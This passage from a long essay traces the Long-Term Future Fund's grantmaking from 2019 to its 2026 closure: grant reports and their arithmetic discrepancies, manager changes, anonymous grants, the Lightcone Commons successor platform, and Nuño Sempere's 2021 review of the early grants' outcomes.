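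Habryka never said that criticism had driven him to write less. His comments suggest instead that he lacked time and had come to think the fund less valuable. This is some evidence against the gloomier predictions, but he was an unusually bad test of them, since even the commenter with the telephone analogy thought he tolerated complaints better than most people would. Anyone the thread had discouraged from becoming a manager would also have had little reason to say so.

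## August 2019 to 2021: later rounds, new managers and shorter reports

On 9 July 2019, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) announced in *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* that Matt Fallshaw was stepping down and Matt Wage would replace him as chair. CEA gave no reason. Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka and Alex Zhu also stayed on. The August round produced another very long report, but over the following year the reports became shorter and often took longer to appear.

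| Round | Total | Grants | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | $415,697 | 13 | Several pages on some grants; on the forum within about six weeks |
| November 2019 | – | – | Short; on the forum in January 2020 |
| April 2020 | $488,350 | 12 | Mostly one to four paragraphs a grant; on the forum after five months |
| September 2020 | $394,200 | 12 | Mostly two to five paragraphs a grant; one grant dated from November 2019 |
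| November 2020 | up to $505,000 | 11 | On the forum on 3 December |
| May 2021 | – | – | At least one anonymous grant |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | $12.16 million | 327 | One report for 16 months |

The September 2020 total combines $327,900 from the regular round with $66,300 for four grants outside it. The November 2020 total combines up to $355,000 for ten projects with one grant of up to $150,000 outside the regular round. In 2022 and early 2023 the fund paid out about $760,000 a month, more than it had typically granted in a whole round in 2019 and 2020. That period's average grant was about $37,000, slightly less than in April 2019, so the fund grew by making many more grants.

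The forum report for August 2019 (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019) gives a different total, $439,197, but the grants on its list add up to $409,197, which is $30,000 less. The fund's own page has the same list, except that one writer receives $20,000 instead of $13,500, and its total matches its list. The writer's extra $6,500 reduces the difference between the two totals to $23,500. Nobody explained the $30,000 discrepancy. The managers may have forgotten to subtract a grant they had recommended to an unnamed person who then took money from another source, but they didn't publish the amount of that grant.

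The April 2020 figures don't add up either. The listed grants come to $552,900, $64,550 more than the stated total. The difference is suspiciously close, but not equal, to the $65,000 grant to Metaculus, the forecasting website. These are probably clerical errors. Still, a donor who wanted to know how much the fund had given away would have had to add up the grants, and even then couldn't have been sure.

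### A note-taking app and a novel

Habryka thought the August grants were about 25% less cost-effective than April's, though he was still very excited about them. The list looked so odd partly because, as he explained, he could only choose among the people who applied. He often recommended a project because it was one of very few of a kind he wanted to exist, even if he could imagine a better one.

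Zhu recommended $10,000 for Roam Research, which made a note-taking application. Roam adapted the Zettelkasten method, in which people draft documents from notes on index cards. Zhu had once doubted that Roam would ever have regular users, but its recent progress changed his mind, and he was using it himself by the time he wrote his explanation. He also cited a MIRI researcher who said the method had doubled his productivity.

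Zhu argued that many effective altruists already relied on a similar program, Workflowy, and that switching to Roam would help them at least as much as Workflowy had. That could be true, but Zhu did not discuss why Roam needed charitable money. A start-up whose product might appeal to anyone who takes notes is more likely than most applicants to attract ordinary investors. The $10,000 grant was for general running costs, including an employee and several contractors, so it can't have lasted long.

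The writer was Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, who wanted three months to see whether she could write an original novel about extinction risk and related themes, such as burnout and cooperation between people with different beliefs. She expected the whole book to take about a year. In the previous two years she had written 1.2 million words of fan fiction, mostly while working full-time, and about ten effective altruists read her drafts.

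Habryka argued that fiction had a strong record of spreading ideas and attracting talented people. His examples included *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Ayn Rand's novels and Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*, an unfinished utopian story that people often credit with inspiring the Royal Society. He claimed that these works had all had large effects, but only that the first had had good ones. As in April, he thought stories were good at teaching habits of thought, but essays were better for presenting data or exact definitions. He worried that Dixon-Luinenburg might lose motivation, or write an engaging book that didn't help anyone understand the issues.

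A commenter, Ben West, agreed that some fiction had changed the world but guessed that most had almost no effect, and asked what would count as success. He suggested one demanding test, which was inclusion on a military reading list, as *Ender's Game* often is. He also asked why *Crystal Society*, a novel clearly about AI alignment, had brought in so many fewer researchers than the Harry Potter story. Habryka liked the test and called the comparison a good question. He promised an answer, but after a reminder he put it off again because he was busy with two grant rounds.

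West's question exposed the weak point in Habryka's case. A list of books that changed history leaves out the many that didn't, so it can show how much a success is worth but not how likely one is. If most attempts fail, though, a three-month trial is a sensible way to fund an attempt. Habryka also addressed the objection that Dixon-Luinenburg already wrote for free. He expected paid, full-time work to improve her work on the parts she found dull, such as editing, and hoped the grant would encourage other writers.

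### Grants explained by a sceptic

In April, the person most in favor of a grant had usually written the explanation for it. In August, Habryka wrote the explanations for three grants that other managers favored more strongly, because he had more time than they did. The three grants were worth $134,715, about a third of the round, and he thought he might not have made them if the decision had been his alone. Readers got a detailed account of his doubts but learned little about why his colleagues had voted yes.

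One of the three was $23,000 for Lynette Bye's productivity coaching. Bye expected to hold more than 600 sessions with about 100 people over the next year. Roughly half of her clients worked at organisations such as MIRI, DeepMind and CEA. She normally charged $125 a call and wanted to charge some people $10 to $50 instead. The whole grant would have paid for those discounts on about 200 to 300 calls. She also planned to coach some people for free and to pay contractors to help her write materials.

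Habryka thought that young people usually lack the work experience to coach others full-time, and that Bye only barely met his high standard. She had published around 60 testimonials, none of which contained any criticism. He concluded that he could learn very little from them, because any fair sample would have included some complaints. Another applicant had asked people to write to the fund anonymously, an approach Habryka much preferred.

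He supported the grant because Bye was organised and seemed to produce small improvements reliably, while many coaches' results are hard to predict. But he inferred this reliability partly from the same testimonials, and he recognised that how she asked her questions might have discouraged both complaints and reports of large gains. Charging clients more would have provided better evidence, because someone who pays $125 for a second call probably found the first one useful, while someone who pays $10 may just be curious.

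Habryka had a more technical disagreement with Chris Chambers, a professor at Cardiff University, who received $36,635 so he could stop teaching and promote Registered Reports. Under this system, a journal reviews a study's plan and agrees to publish the results before the researchers collect any data, so it can't favor striking results. Journals normally do favor them, so studies that find nothing tend to go unpublished and the published evidence looks stronger than it is.

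Habryka supported wider use of the system but thought that requiring it for all clinical trials, as Chambers wanted, would be harmful. He imagined researchers testing 100 treatments, each unlikely to work. No leading journal would promise space to any of them in advance, so the one treatment that worked would end up in an obscure journal where few doctors would read about it. He wasn't very worried, because he expected at most 10% to 30% of leading journals' papers to go through the system.

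Hauke Hillebrandt, whose organisation Let's Fund had first researched the project, disagreed and thought requiring the system for every trial would do more good than harm. Even Habryka's example gives good reason to agree with Hillebrandt. If 99 of the treatments do nothing, about five will still appear to work at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. A journal that waits for striking results will then publish several false discoveries alongside the real one. Habryka was right that readers need help finding important results, but a journal could provide that with a prominent news item after the trial.

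The grant's connection to the long-term future was looser. The application's main argument was that better evidence would make science, especially medicine, more efficient. Habryka saw the grant as a hedge, worth more if global catastrophes were less likely and further off than he believed.

### Specialists and a private search

Zhu left early in 2020. Wage replaced him with Adam Gleave, a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, and Asya Bergal, who worked at AI Impacts. Each had first served a trial round. The Long-Term Future Fund (2020) wanted people who could assess AI safety research, and expected more good applications in that area.

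Choosing managers from such a small field quickly led to conflicts of interest. In the September 2020 round, the two largest grants, $75,000 each, went to CHAI and AI Impacts, and together they made up 46% of the money granted in the regular round. Gleave and Bergal each stepped aside from the decision about their own group.

The fund's relationship with CEA also changed. Jonas Vollmer, previously an adviser to the fund, joined CEA in 2020 as head of EA Funds, which expected to leave CEA's core team within six to twelve months. EA Funds began operating independently at the end of the year but remained part of the same legal entity. When it announced its new teams in March 2021, Vollmer and Deere described it as legally part of CEA, and a commenter pointed out that it operated separately.

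CEA's trustees also kept a role in choosing who ran the fund. Three of them, including Nick Beckstead, sat with Vollmer on the committee that chose the new managers. The committee made Bergal chair of the Long-Term Future Fund and appointed Habryka and Gleave alongside her. Toner left, and Wage became an adviser.

EA Funds had recruited for three of its funds at once between December 2020 and February 2021, without advertising. Current managers, trustees and advisers nominated people, who could then nominate others, and 66 new candidates applied. Applicants assessed a grant application and proposed projects that the fund might help to start, and candidates for chair also wrote a strategy. EA Funds then checked references and interviewed some candidates. The new managers would serve for two years, with the first round as a trial.

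Vollmer and Deere gave three reasons for keeping the search private. Managers handle large sums and sensitive information, so EA Funds wanted people whose records it could check. It also believed that well-connected managers did better, and that a public search would waste many people's time. Vollmer and Deere admitted that relying on informal references risked creating an echo chamber.

The fund also took on three guest managers for one round: Daniel Eth, Evan Hubinger and Ozzie Gooen, who had twice received money from it. A commenter, Brian Tan, suggested a public form for anyone who wanted to be a guest. Vollmer objected that 200 people spending an hour each on it would use 200 hours, while the five people EA Funds might appoint would work only about 250 hours in total. Tan replied that the first form could take ten minutes, and that only the best 10 to 30 people would need to fill in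 a longer one. That would cut the total to about 43 to 63 hours, which answered most of the objection about applicants' time. EA Funds would still have had to read the forms, and Vollmer said it had no quick way of doing that.

Vollmer and Deere preferred managers who couldn't already spend a large foundation's money, for example through a job at one, but Bergal had just accepted a role at Open Philanthropy when she was appointed. They expected the benefits of appointing her to outweigh the drawbacks but didn't explain why. Donors had reason to want an explanation, because Beckstead had neglected the fund partly in favour of his own job at Open Philanthropy. Unlike him, Bergal had two permanent colleagues who could keep the fund going if she was busy.

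### Why Habryka wrote less

The August 2019 report included several pages on a single grant, partly because Habryka had help with the writing. He and Ben Pace, who worked with him on LessWrong, discussed each grant, divided the first drafts between them and revised them together. But the managers were still volunteers and could not easily keep this up alongside their jobs.

In the report on the April 2020 round, Habryka gave only a 40% chance of writing longer explanations for either that round or the next. When someone asked in December 2020 why he had lost enthusiasm for the fund, he said he had written a "long rant" for his colleagues that was far from publishable. He had tried to edit it, but the fund changed faster than he could revise. By then he was more excited about the fund than he had been in a long time.

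He did give part of the explanation elsewhere in the same question session. He thought managers had felt pressure to make less risky grants, that this had greatly reduced the fund's expected value, and that Zhu's departure had been a great loss for this reason. The short reports therefore partly reflected a disagreement about what the fund should support, though he had also lacked time.

A 2020 survey suggests that some of the pressure came from donors. On average, they rated their likelihood of recommending the fund to a friend at 6.5 out of 10, although some gave lower scores only because their friends weren't interested in the long-term future. Some wanted more grants to established institutions. Others were surprised by how much money went to AI, so EA Funds stopped suggesting a default split of donations and required donors to choose their funds themselves.

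### Four days of questions

The question session ran from 4 to 7 December 2020. It partly replaced the long reports, since donors could now ask about whatever mattered to them. The managers also published a description of how they chose grants.

One commenter noticed that none of the grants in the three most recent reports looked obviously foolish, while many in April 2019 had. The commenter took this as a bad sign, because a fund should be able to find good projects that donors can't recognise from public information. If donors can approve every grant at a glance, the managers are probably turning down some of the best ones. The commenter would also have wrongly dismissed several of the 2019 grants. Open Philanthropy had a rule that could help, which let its grantmakers spend up to 10% of their money on projects without having to convince its leaders.

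Gleave replied that a fund whose choices donors can understand is easier to hold to account and attracts more money, even if it misses some good projects. He preferred fairly cautious grants himself, and voted much as he would have with his own money. Another manager said the fund heard about twice as many complaints about taking too many risks as about taking too few.

The voting system also favoured caution. The managers still scored applications from −5 to +5, but now averaged the scores and generally funded applications that reached 2.5. With five managers voting, one +5 and four zeros averaged only 1, so the other four each had to give about +2. It was therefore wrong to say, as in one reply, that a project would be funded if one manager was very excited and the others weren't opposed. In 2019 a manager that excited could have funded the project from a personal share of the budget, unless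 a colleague vetoed the grant.

When asked about the fund's biggest mistakes, Vollmer said he thought some of the April 2019 grants, made while he was an adviser, weren't good and that some of the criticism had been correct. He wouldn't say which grants because naming them might hurt the recipients, so donors couldn't tell whether he meant the ones they had objected to.

Gleave thought the worst mistake was unclear communication with new donors, some of whom had expected the fund to work on climate change. A commenter agreed and complained that the website still mentioned AI and pandemics together as the fund's main concerns. By the commenter's count, AI projects had received more than half of the fund's money, about 19 times the $114,000 for pandemics. Open Philanthropy spent only about $1.50 on AI for every dollar it spent on preventing biological catastrophes.

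Vollmer answered that few people applied with pandemic projects, and that the sentence also had to encourage such applications. The commenter rightly thought that informing donors mattered more, and proposed a simple way to do both, which was to state that most grants so far had gone to AI and invite applications in other areas. The 2021 appointments made the imbalance harder to correct, because the permanent managers knew most about AI and broad questions of long-term strategy.

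Habryka also explained why the fund supported so many individuals. He said that Open Philanthropy very rarely made grants below about $300,000, and that many donors didn't like supporting individuals because they couldn't deduct the gift from their taxes. CEA could use tax-deductible donations to make such grants. All but one of the November 2020 grants went to individuals. The fund had focused less on individuals earlier that year, when three established organisations received $268,200, nearly half of the money on the April list.

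The November 2020 round drew three times as many applications as the previous one and twice as many good ones, which the managers attributed to better publicity, particularly through 80,000 Hours. One manager estimated that the fund could spend $2 million over the next year without lowering its standards. The fund had about $315,000 left and had received about $1.2 million in donations so far that year.

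### Recipients without names

In the November 2020 round, the managers heard that their public reports might put some people off applying. A grant description can include a frank assessment of the recipient, and future employers can find it by searching for the person's name. By May 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund could make anonymous grants, and did so in that month's round. It could also refer applicants to private donors, who didn't have to report anything publicly.

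The option became popular. The Long-Term Future Fund's report for January 2022 to April 2023 mentions 52 recipients who asked for no public report. Their grants, worth $1.41 million in total, were equivalent to about 16% of the grants the fund paid in that period and 12% of the money. They averaged about $27,000, well below the overall average, so most of the recipients were probably individuals or small projects.

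Anonymity was fair to someone leaving a job or working on a sensitive subject. But it deprived donors of the check that had worked best in 2019, when readers who knew a project could correct the managers' mistakes. The fund could have published each grant's purpose and amount without the name. That would have protected most people, although in a field this small a precise description can identify someone.

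Because one report covered 16 months, donors could also wait well over a year to read why the fund had made a grant. By then it was usually too late to object or offer useful advice. The managers had far more to report on than in 2019, when Habryka could not keep up with a dozen or so grants a round.

### From a shared fund to a shared platform

The larger fund was also harder to finance. In 2023 EA Funds planned to depend less on Open Philanthropy. The Long-Term Future Fund (2023) was uncertain about its future income, so it temporarily put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that met its standards. One commenter suspected that their own application was on hold and had spoken to another applicant who didn't know about the measure. That September, while the fund was looking for a new chair, Linch told readers in *How is the search going for the new LTFF chair?* that it could be an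 unusually good time to donate.

In April 2025, EA Funds announced that it would give up its independence and merge with CEA. As the Long-Term Future Fund prepared to close in 2026, it planned to put about $2 million into a new platform run by Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure. The platform also imported the fund's recent applications so that applicants didn't have to start again.

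Habryka's launch post for Lightcone Commons describes a different way to share the work of choosing grants. Donors keep control of their money. Evaluators investigate applications, rank the projects they would fund and suggest an amount for each. A donor can follow one or more evaluators or choose projects directly. When several donors want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round.

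Suppose one donor is giving away $2 million and another $1 million. The larger donor wants a project to receive up to $150,000, and the smaller up to $100,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, so the larger donor pays about $66,700 and the smaller about $33,300. The larger donor then pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

Nobody averages the evaluators' scores, so a project that one evaluator loves can go ahead if a donor trusts that evaluator, even if everyone else is unimpressed. This removes the pressure towards safe choices that Habryka disliked at the fund. It also gives up a safeguard, since in 2019 he had thought a group needed at least three people to catch the dangers in a proposal. Evaluators can still warn each other and the donors, but they can't veto a grant they consider harmful.

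Evaluators receive 2% of the money that donors direct through them, and Lightcone charges another 3%. On a $40,000 grant, the two fees total $2,000, the same amount Habryka once guessed CEA spent on processing a grant. On a $10,000 grant, the evaluator earns $200. Habryka estimated in 2019 that proper vetting takes 5 to 10 hours, so this would work out to $20 to $40 an hour, and evaluators earn nothing for applications they turn down. They therefore have an incentive to find large grants and little reason to spend time on small ones.

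Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. The largest tentative pledges were $10 million from the investor Jaan Tallinn, conditional on other donors matching it, and about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz, whose money Open Philanthropy had distributed for years. According to Lightcone Commons, the grants for that round have now been decided. Applicants apply once, and several donors can consider the application, which partly addresses the complaint from 2017 that a pooled fund left rejected applicants with nobody else to ask.

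Small donors have less to gain. Habryka invited people who give away at least $100,000 a year, and they can read every application and almost every evaluation before committing money. Evaluators decide who sees their reasoning and don't have to publish it. In 2019, by contrast, someone giving $50 a month to the Long-Term Future Fund could read the same explanations as its largest donor.

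## June 2021: how the early grants turned out

The managers of 2019 had no time to follow up on their grants. Outsiders had no systematic account of what the money had achieved until 16 June 2021, when the forecasting researcher Nuño Sempere published *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021), which graded the committee's first two rounds, November 2018 and April 2019. He was surprised that neither the fund nor one of its large donors had already done this.

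### The reviewer and his method

In the post, Sempere credited Ozzie Gooen with the idea for the review. Gooen had received $90,000 in the two rounds it covers and was a guest manager of the fund that spring. Sempere had also received a grant from the fund, which he didn't mention in the post. EA Funds' *November 2020* (2020) lists $41,337 for him to do a year of independent research, partly on forecasting with Gooen and partly on when a social movement should spend its money instead of investing it.

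Sempere left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of what he called a perceived conflict of interest. He didn't name them, though Gooen's two are obvious candidates. He also didn't grade projects that people had told him about without expecting him to evaluate them. He called the overall result disappointing, so he doesn't seem to have tried to flatter anyone, though someone who may want to apply to a fund again has a reason to be lenient.

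He graded 23 grants and left out five. The total of 28 matches the two rounds only if he included Lauren Lee's project and the Harry Potter books, which private donors paid for. His amounts add up to $998,650, $20,000 less than the managers recommended in those rounds, and he didn't explain the difference.

For each recipient, Sempere briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum. He wanted 80% of the value of a full evaluation for 20% of the time. He contacted few people, partly to keep the cost down and partly to see how much an outsider could find out. These were his results:

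| Grade | Money | Share of money | Grants | Share of grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | $178,500 | 22% | 6 | 26% |
| As successful as expected | $147,250 | 18% | 5 | 22% |
| Less successful than hoped | $80,000 | 10% | 3 | 13% |
| Unsuccessful | $110,000 | 14% | 3 | 13% |
| Very little information | $287,900 | 36% | 6 | 26% |
| Total | $803,650 | | 23 | |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30 to 40%, but didn't show how he calculated it. Of the 23 grants, 11 (48%) did at least as well as expected, and they received 40% of the money. If you count the five grants he left out, the 11 successes make up 39% of the grants.

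The six grants with very little information affect the success rate more than the choice between these figures does. If all six failed, the rate is 48%, and if all six succeeded, it is 74%. Sempere was at first inclined to read silence as failure, but when he followed up with some of the quiet recipients, he learned that several had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Counting all six as failures therefore understates the success rate. Leaving them out, which gives 11 successes out of 17, probably overstates it, because people tend to write more about projects that worked.

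### Expected by whom?

One reader asked whose expectations Sempere meant: the managers' when they made the grant, his own, or what donors expect from this kind of giving in general. Sempere agreed that this was tricky. Ideally he would have measured the good done per dollar, but that was impractical across such different projects, so he had asked whether each grant achieved the purpose in its writeup, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed.

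The grants were hard to grade because the fund managers had seldom described in their writeups what success would look like. Habryka had explained his hopes for some grants at length, but Wage had written only one paragraph about Lucius Caviola's two years at Harvard. Sempere couldn't see the applications either, so for many grants he had to decide for himself what would have been reasonable to expect, two years later, when he already knew some of what had happened. A modest project that did what it promised could also get a better grade than an ambitious one that fell short but did far more good.

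Two years is long enough to judge a workshop, but short for judging a line of research. It is even shorter for judging the effect of giving a novel to teenagers, some of whom would still have been at school when he did his searches.

Sempere published two of his evaluations in full, and the results of both depended heavily on the measure used. Robert Miles's nine videos since the grant had averaged 107,000 views, up from about 20,000 before. Assuming one such grant a year, Sempere put the cost at 7 cents a view (two payments of $39,000 for 963,000 views would make it 8). He noted that Miles also earned about $12,000 a year from supporters on Patreon, so the fund deserved only part of the credit, but he thought even 30 cents a view would be cheap. He graded the grant "more successful than expected", while admitting that nobody knew whether the videos had served their purpose of producing researchers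 or donors.

The other was Kocherga, the Moscow café. Sempere found it hard to assess because its website was in Russian, so he wrote to its organiser, Vyacheslav Matyuhin, who told him that the $50,000 had kept Kocherga running until 2020, when it could support itself. It had since moved online and was holding 8 to 12 events a week, with 100 to 120 registrations. That is about the attendance it had before the grant. Sempere thought the case for its impact was much the same as it had been three years earlier, and graded the grant "as successful as expected". Someone who had expected the grant to help Kocherga grow could reasonably have graded it lower.

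No second person graded the grants independently. A commenter who had worked with Sempere and read his private notes said that few of the results were surprising, and that a regular reader of LessWrong and the EA Forum could guess most of them from the list of names. This makes gross errors less likely. But it also suggests that the grades may partly measure how visible people were on those two websites, where Habryka had also looked for evidence of good judgment when he chose the grants.

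### The grades Sempere kept private

Sempere had written up every grant he graded. In *What should the norms around privacy and evaluation in the EA community be?* (2021), which he posted alongside the review, he listed five options, from publishing everything to publishing only the summary. He chose the second most cautious option, publishing the summary with two examples: Miles, because he was a fairly public figure, and Matyuhin, whose permission he sought.

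He worried that a bad public grade would hurt people who had taken a sensible risk and failed, and that others might treat them worse because of it. His judgments were also speculative, and a mistake would mostly harm the person it was about. He thought it was generally acceptable to evaluate organisations and public figures publicly. He was unsure whether evaluators should let people respond before publication. Doing so might give readers a more accurate picture, but it takes a lot of extra work.

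Some of the current managers saw the private version, and a few found it at least somewhat useful. One 2019 recipient commented that Sempere was welcome to publish the evaluation of their grant. Another reader had assumed that this grant was among the five Sempere had left out.

Sempere's caution was considerate, but a recipient he had wrongly marked down would probably never find out, and so could not correct him. That kind of correction had worked well in 2019, when Greg Colbourn of the EA Hotel could tell Habryka that he was wrong about the newspapers.

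Because Sempere published each category's total to the dollar, readers can infer slightly more about individual grants than he intended. The $26,250 for Tessa Alexanian's meeting on biological risk must be among the grants that did as well as expected, because it was the only amount in the two rounds ending in $250. CFAR's $150,000, the largest grant of the two rounds, is too large for any of the four categories that carry a verdict. It can't be one of the five excluded grants either, since no other four grants add up to the remaining $45,000. Unless the missing $20,000 is part of a larger error, Sempere must have put CFAR under "very little information", where it would account for just over half of the money.

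### What is a good hit rate?

Sempere was disappointed by the success rate but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. He had in mind hits-based giving, in which a funder accepts many failures for the sake of a few enormous successes.

Another commenter's first reaction was the opposite. So many successes suggested that the managers weren't taking enough risk, though the commenter wasn't sure they would still think so after another hour's thought. A third person set aside the six grants with little information and counted six that went better than expected, five as expected and six worse. To them, this looked like good calibration, meaning that the managers' expectations had been about right on average. That reading assumes that the expectations were the managers', but many were Sempere's.

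Sempere found it odd to become more enthusiastic about a fund because more of its projects had failed. He thought this made sense only in special circumstances. A run of failures would be good news if it showed that the funder was choosing from a pool of duds and a few huge successes, and if that pool was worth much more on average than safe projects. He didn't think most grants were like lottery tickets. He expected a good research group to have many successes of very different sizes, and he would think less of a group that kept failing.

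His critic replied that a funder who picks projects that look safe might systematically miss the rare, very large successes, and so have a high success rate but do less good on average. In an invented example, a cautious fund makes 20 equal grants, of which 16 do twice as much good as an ordinary donation and four do nothing. A risky fund makes 20 grants of the same size, of which two do 50 times as much good as an ordinary donation and 18 do nothing. The cautious fund succeeds 80% of the time and the risky one 10%, but the risky fund does about three times as much good in total.

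Sempere's categories can't distinguish these funds, because "more successful than expected" covers both grants that did slightly better than expected and grants that did extremely well. One commenter wanted a separate category for the latter, and said that all that mattered was whether any grant belonged in it. Sempere agreed, and said the lack of any estimate of total value was one of the parts he liked least.

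Even with better categories, 23 grants would have been too few to judge how well the fund chose them. If each grant had a 5% chance of a huge success, a set of 23 would contain none about 31% of the time, so a fund could choose very well and still have no huge success after two rounds.

Jonas Vollmer, who ran EA Funds, welcomed the review and wanted more people to examine its grants. Asked whether the fund could pay for such work, he suggested paying $2,000 for any evaluation that scored above 120 in the forum's voting, whatever it concluded, because he wanted to avoid paying people to say what EA Funds hoped to hear. He admitted that people could game the rule, and a popular post isn't necessarily accurate.

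### The biosecurity meeting

The grant for Alexanian's meeting, Catalyst, is the best documented of the small April grants because the six organisers published a long retrospective in 2021. The fund had rejected their first application in December 2018. They had planned to hold the meeting in October 2019, but a family emergency delayed it until 22 February 2020. They thought the delay vastly improved the meeting, because six months would have been too little time to prepare.

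About 100 people came to the event, including students, amateur biologists, policymakers and FBI officers who work on weapons of mass destruction. It took place four days before the first reported case of community spread of COVID-19 in the United States. The organisers thought they would have had to cancel if they had scheduled it a week later.

The organisers spent more than planned on food and much less on speakers' travel, and returned some of the grant. They volunteered between 350 and 500 hours. The organiser who received the money personally worried for weeks about a tax bill on roughly $30,000 of apparent income, and advised others to ask funders about tax at the start.

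In a survey after the event, 30 of 35 people said they would attend a similar one and the other five said they might. One participant said they had become 10% more likely to apply to work on biosecurity research at an effective altruist organisation, and another had received offers of help from the FBI officers. About two thirds of attendees didn't respond, and those who enjoyed the event most may have been the most likely to reply. The organisers planned another survey after six months, but the pandemic disrupted that plan. A contractor had deleted the audio from the recordings of the talks, so the organisers couldn't share them.

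The organisers were not fully satisfied with this evidence and didn't know what a good method would have been. Sempere's rating of "as successful as expected" seems fair for the day itself. We don't know whether it made anyone safer from a pandemic, even though these organisers tried harder than most recipients to measure what they had achieved.

### Five recipients since 2019

Alex Turner finished his doctorate and joined Google DeepMind. His research on impact also led to a proof, presented at NeurIPS in 2021, that in many simple settings most goals give an AI system a reason to keep its options open. He later moved on to other subjects, such as steering language models by altering their internal activity. Habryka had admired how Turner worked but doubted the value of impact measures, and Turner's career fits both opinions. But Turner was already doing this research while he taught, so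 the $30,000 may only have sped it up.

The fund continued to pay for Miles's videos, granting him $121,575 in 2023 for a year of videos, podcasts and work on a community for people new to AI safety. *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund*, by a former manager who also worked at Open Philanthropy, lists him among seven "great" recipients. None of the other six was in the April 2019 round. The manager was naming favourites from years of grants, so the list is weak evidence about that round as a whole, but it matches Sempere's assessment of Miles.

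Metaculus had thousands of users before the fund supported it, and attracted other funders afterwards. It found the full-time leader Habryka had wanted for it, later became a public-benefit corporation (a company with a legal duty to pursue a social aim as well as profit), and is still running.

The AI Safety Camp received another grant within months, $29,000 for its fifth event, in the November 2019 round (EA Funds, 2019). The camp later moved online and was still running in 2025. Its continued operation shows that people wanted to take part, but doesn't show that it produced researchers who would otherwise have done something else.

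Ought built Elicit, a research assistant based on language models, which became a separate company in 2023. A fund manager once explained that the fund mainly gave early money to projects in the hope that larger funders would support them when they were ready to grow. Larger funders did support Ought, but they had found it without the fund's help. Longterm Wiki's *Unrestricted donation* records a grant to Ought of $525,000 in May 2018, six months before the fund first gave it anything, and later grants of $1 million in November 2019 and $5 million in 2022. The fund's two grants to Ought, $60,000 in all, can't have made much difference.

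These five are among the best-known names on the April list, so their outcomes are weak evidence of how the typical recipient did. People who gave up after six months are harder to trace.

### Did the disputed grants do worse?

Sempere's published results give individual verdicts on only two grants, and a third, on Catalyst, can be worked out from the published figures. They don't show how each of the other grants turned out. Miles's videos, which an anonymous critic had mocked in 2019, got the top grade. Nobody has published a check on whether the Harry Potter novels changed what any olympiad contestant went on to do, or on what came of Lee's work on burnout.

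Managers had disclosed ties to three April recipients: CFAR, Anand Srinivasan and Connor Flexman. Sempere apparently couldn't reach a verdict on CFAR, and the grades for the other two are private. Publishing them would not settle much about whether the ties affected how the grants turned out. In his results, 12 of the 23 grants were not clear successes, so if ties made no difference, three grants picked at random would all be in that group about one time in eight.

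Roam Research shows how easily a single case could mislead in the other direction. Its chief executive was a friend and former housemate of Zhu's. The commenter who wanted a category for extreme successes suggested that Roam might belong in it, but hadn't thought about it much. Roam received its $10,000 in August 2019 and another $20,000 that November, so it was outside the rounds that Sempere reviewed. Roam's popularity with note-takers might have made the funding look brilliant, but it would not show that the money had improved the long-run future.

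Sempere found some tentative patterns. Recipients who had already done the kind of work they applied for did significantly better. Individuals did better than organisations, of which there were very few. Conferences and workshops generally took place as planned. Most people with a definite research direction produced visible results, and those without visible results seemed to have had vaguer plans. He warned that he might have judged some plans vague because they had failed.

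The finding about experience is relevant to the dispute over funding strangers because it supports choosing people by their past work, which an outsider can show as well as a friend can. His colleague drew the same distinction, saying that people who had already provided value went on to provide more, and that this was different from seeming prestigious. Choosing people this way does favour applicants who can afford to work unpaid until somebody notices them.

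### Later assessments

Readers had asked Sempere how the fund compared with other grantmakers, but there was little to compare it with. One forum commenter found no public assessment of the results of CEA's EA Grants or its grants to community groups.

In 2023 Giving What We Can, which advises donors, began evaluating the people who choose grants and charities. According to its *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023), it decided to recommend the Long-Term Future Fund as a top-rated fund. Giving What We Can also split the budget of its own Risks and Resilience Fund equally between the Long-Term Future Fund and the Emerging Challenges Fund, which is run by the philanthropic adviser Longview. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, found no clear reason to think that a donor's next dollar would do more good at one than at the other.

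This finding is weaker than "top-rated" suggests. Giving What We Can spent an average of about ten working days on each organisation, including planning and discussion. Its researchers had limited expertise in catastrophic risks, and they noted that experts in the field often disagree about whether a particular grant does good or harm. Giving What We Can had also started Longview's fund itself, and Townsend mainly assessed whether that fund's process for choosing grants looked sound. With so little time and so few measurable results, nobody could have shown which fund had done more good. The tie is evidence that both were reasonable choices for donors, but not that they were equally effective.

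In June 2024, a less friendly outsider went back to individual grants. Nicolae (2024), in *Review of Past Grants*, complained that EA Funds published what it paid for but not the results, and singled out a $100,000 grant for a video game. In the discussion, one commenter defended the idea by pointing to an earlier game about an AI that makes paperclips. Several people had told the commenter that this game led them to ideas about AI safety, and the commenter guessed that this alone had been worth more than $100,000. However, one game's success is only weak evidence that another will succeed.

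Another commenter accepted that only one grant in ten might be a huge win, but wanted evidence that the fund had ever made such a grant. They suggested paying an outside evaluator and having managers label their long shots in advance. Labels would have fixed one of Sempere's main problems at almost no cost. If long shots carried labels such as "probably nothing, possibly a new field", managers couldn't later present one as a safe project that went slightly wrong, or claim that every failed grant had been a long shot.

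When the fund closed in 2026, its managers passed about $1 million to the Transformative AI Fund, and Giving What We Can considered this a good sign. But the new fund has different managers and a narrower scope, and Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* rules out relying on the 2023 evaluation to judge it. Giving What We Can plans to evaluate the new fund once it has made enough grants to review, most likely in early 2027.
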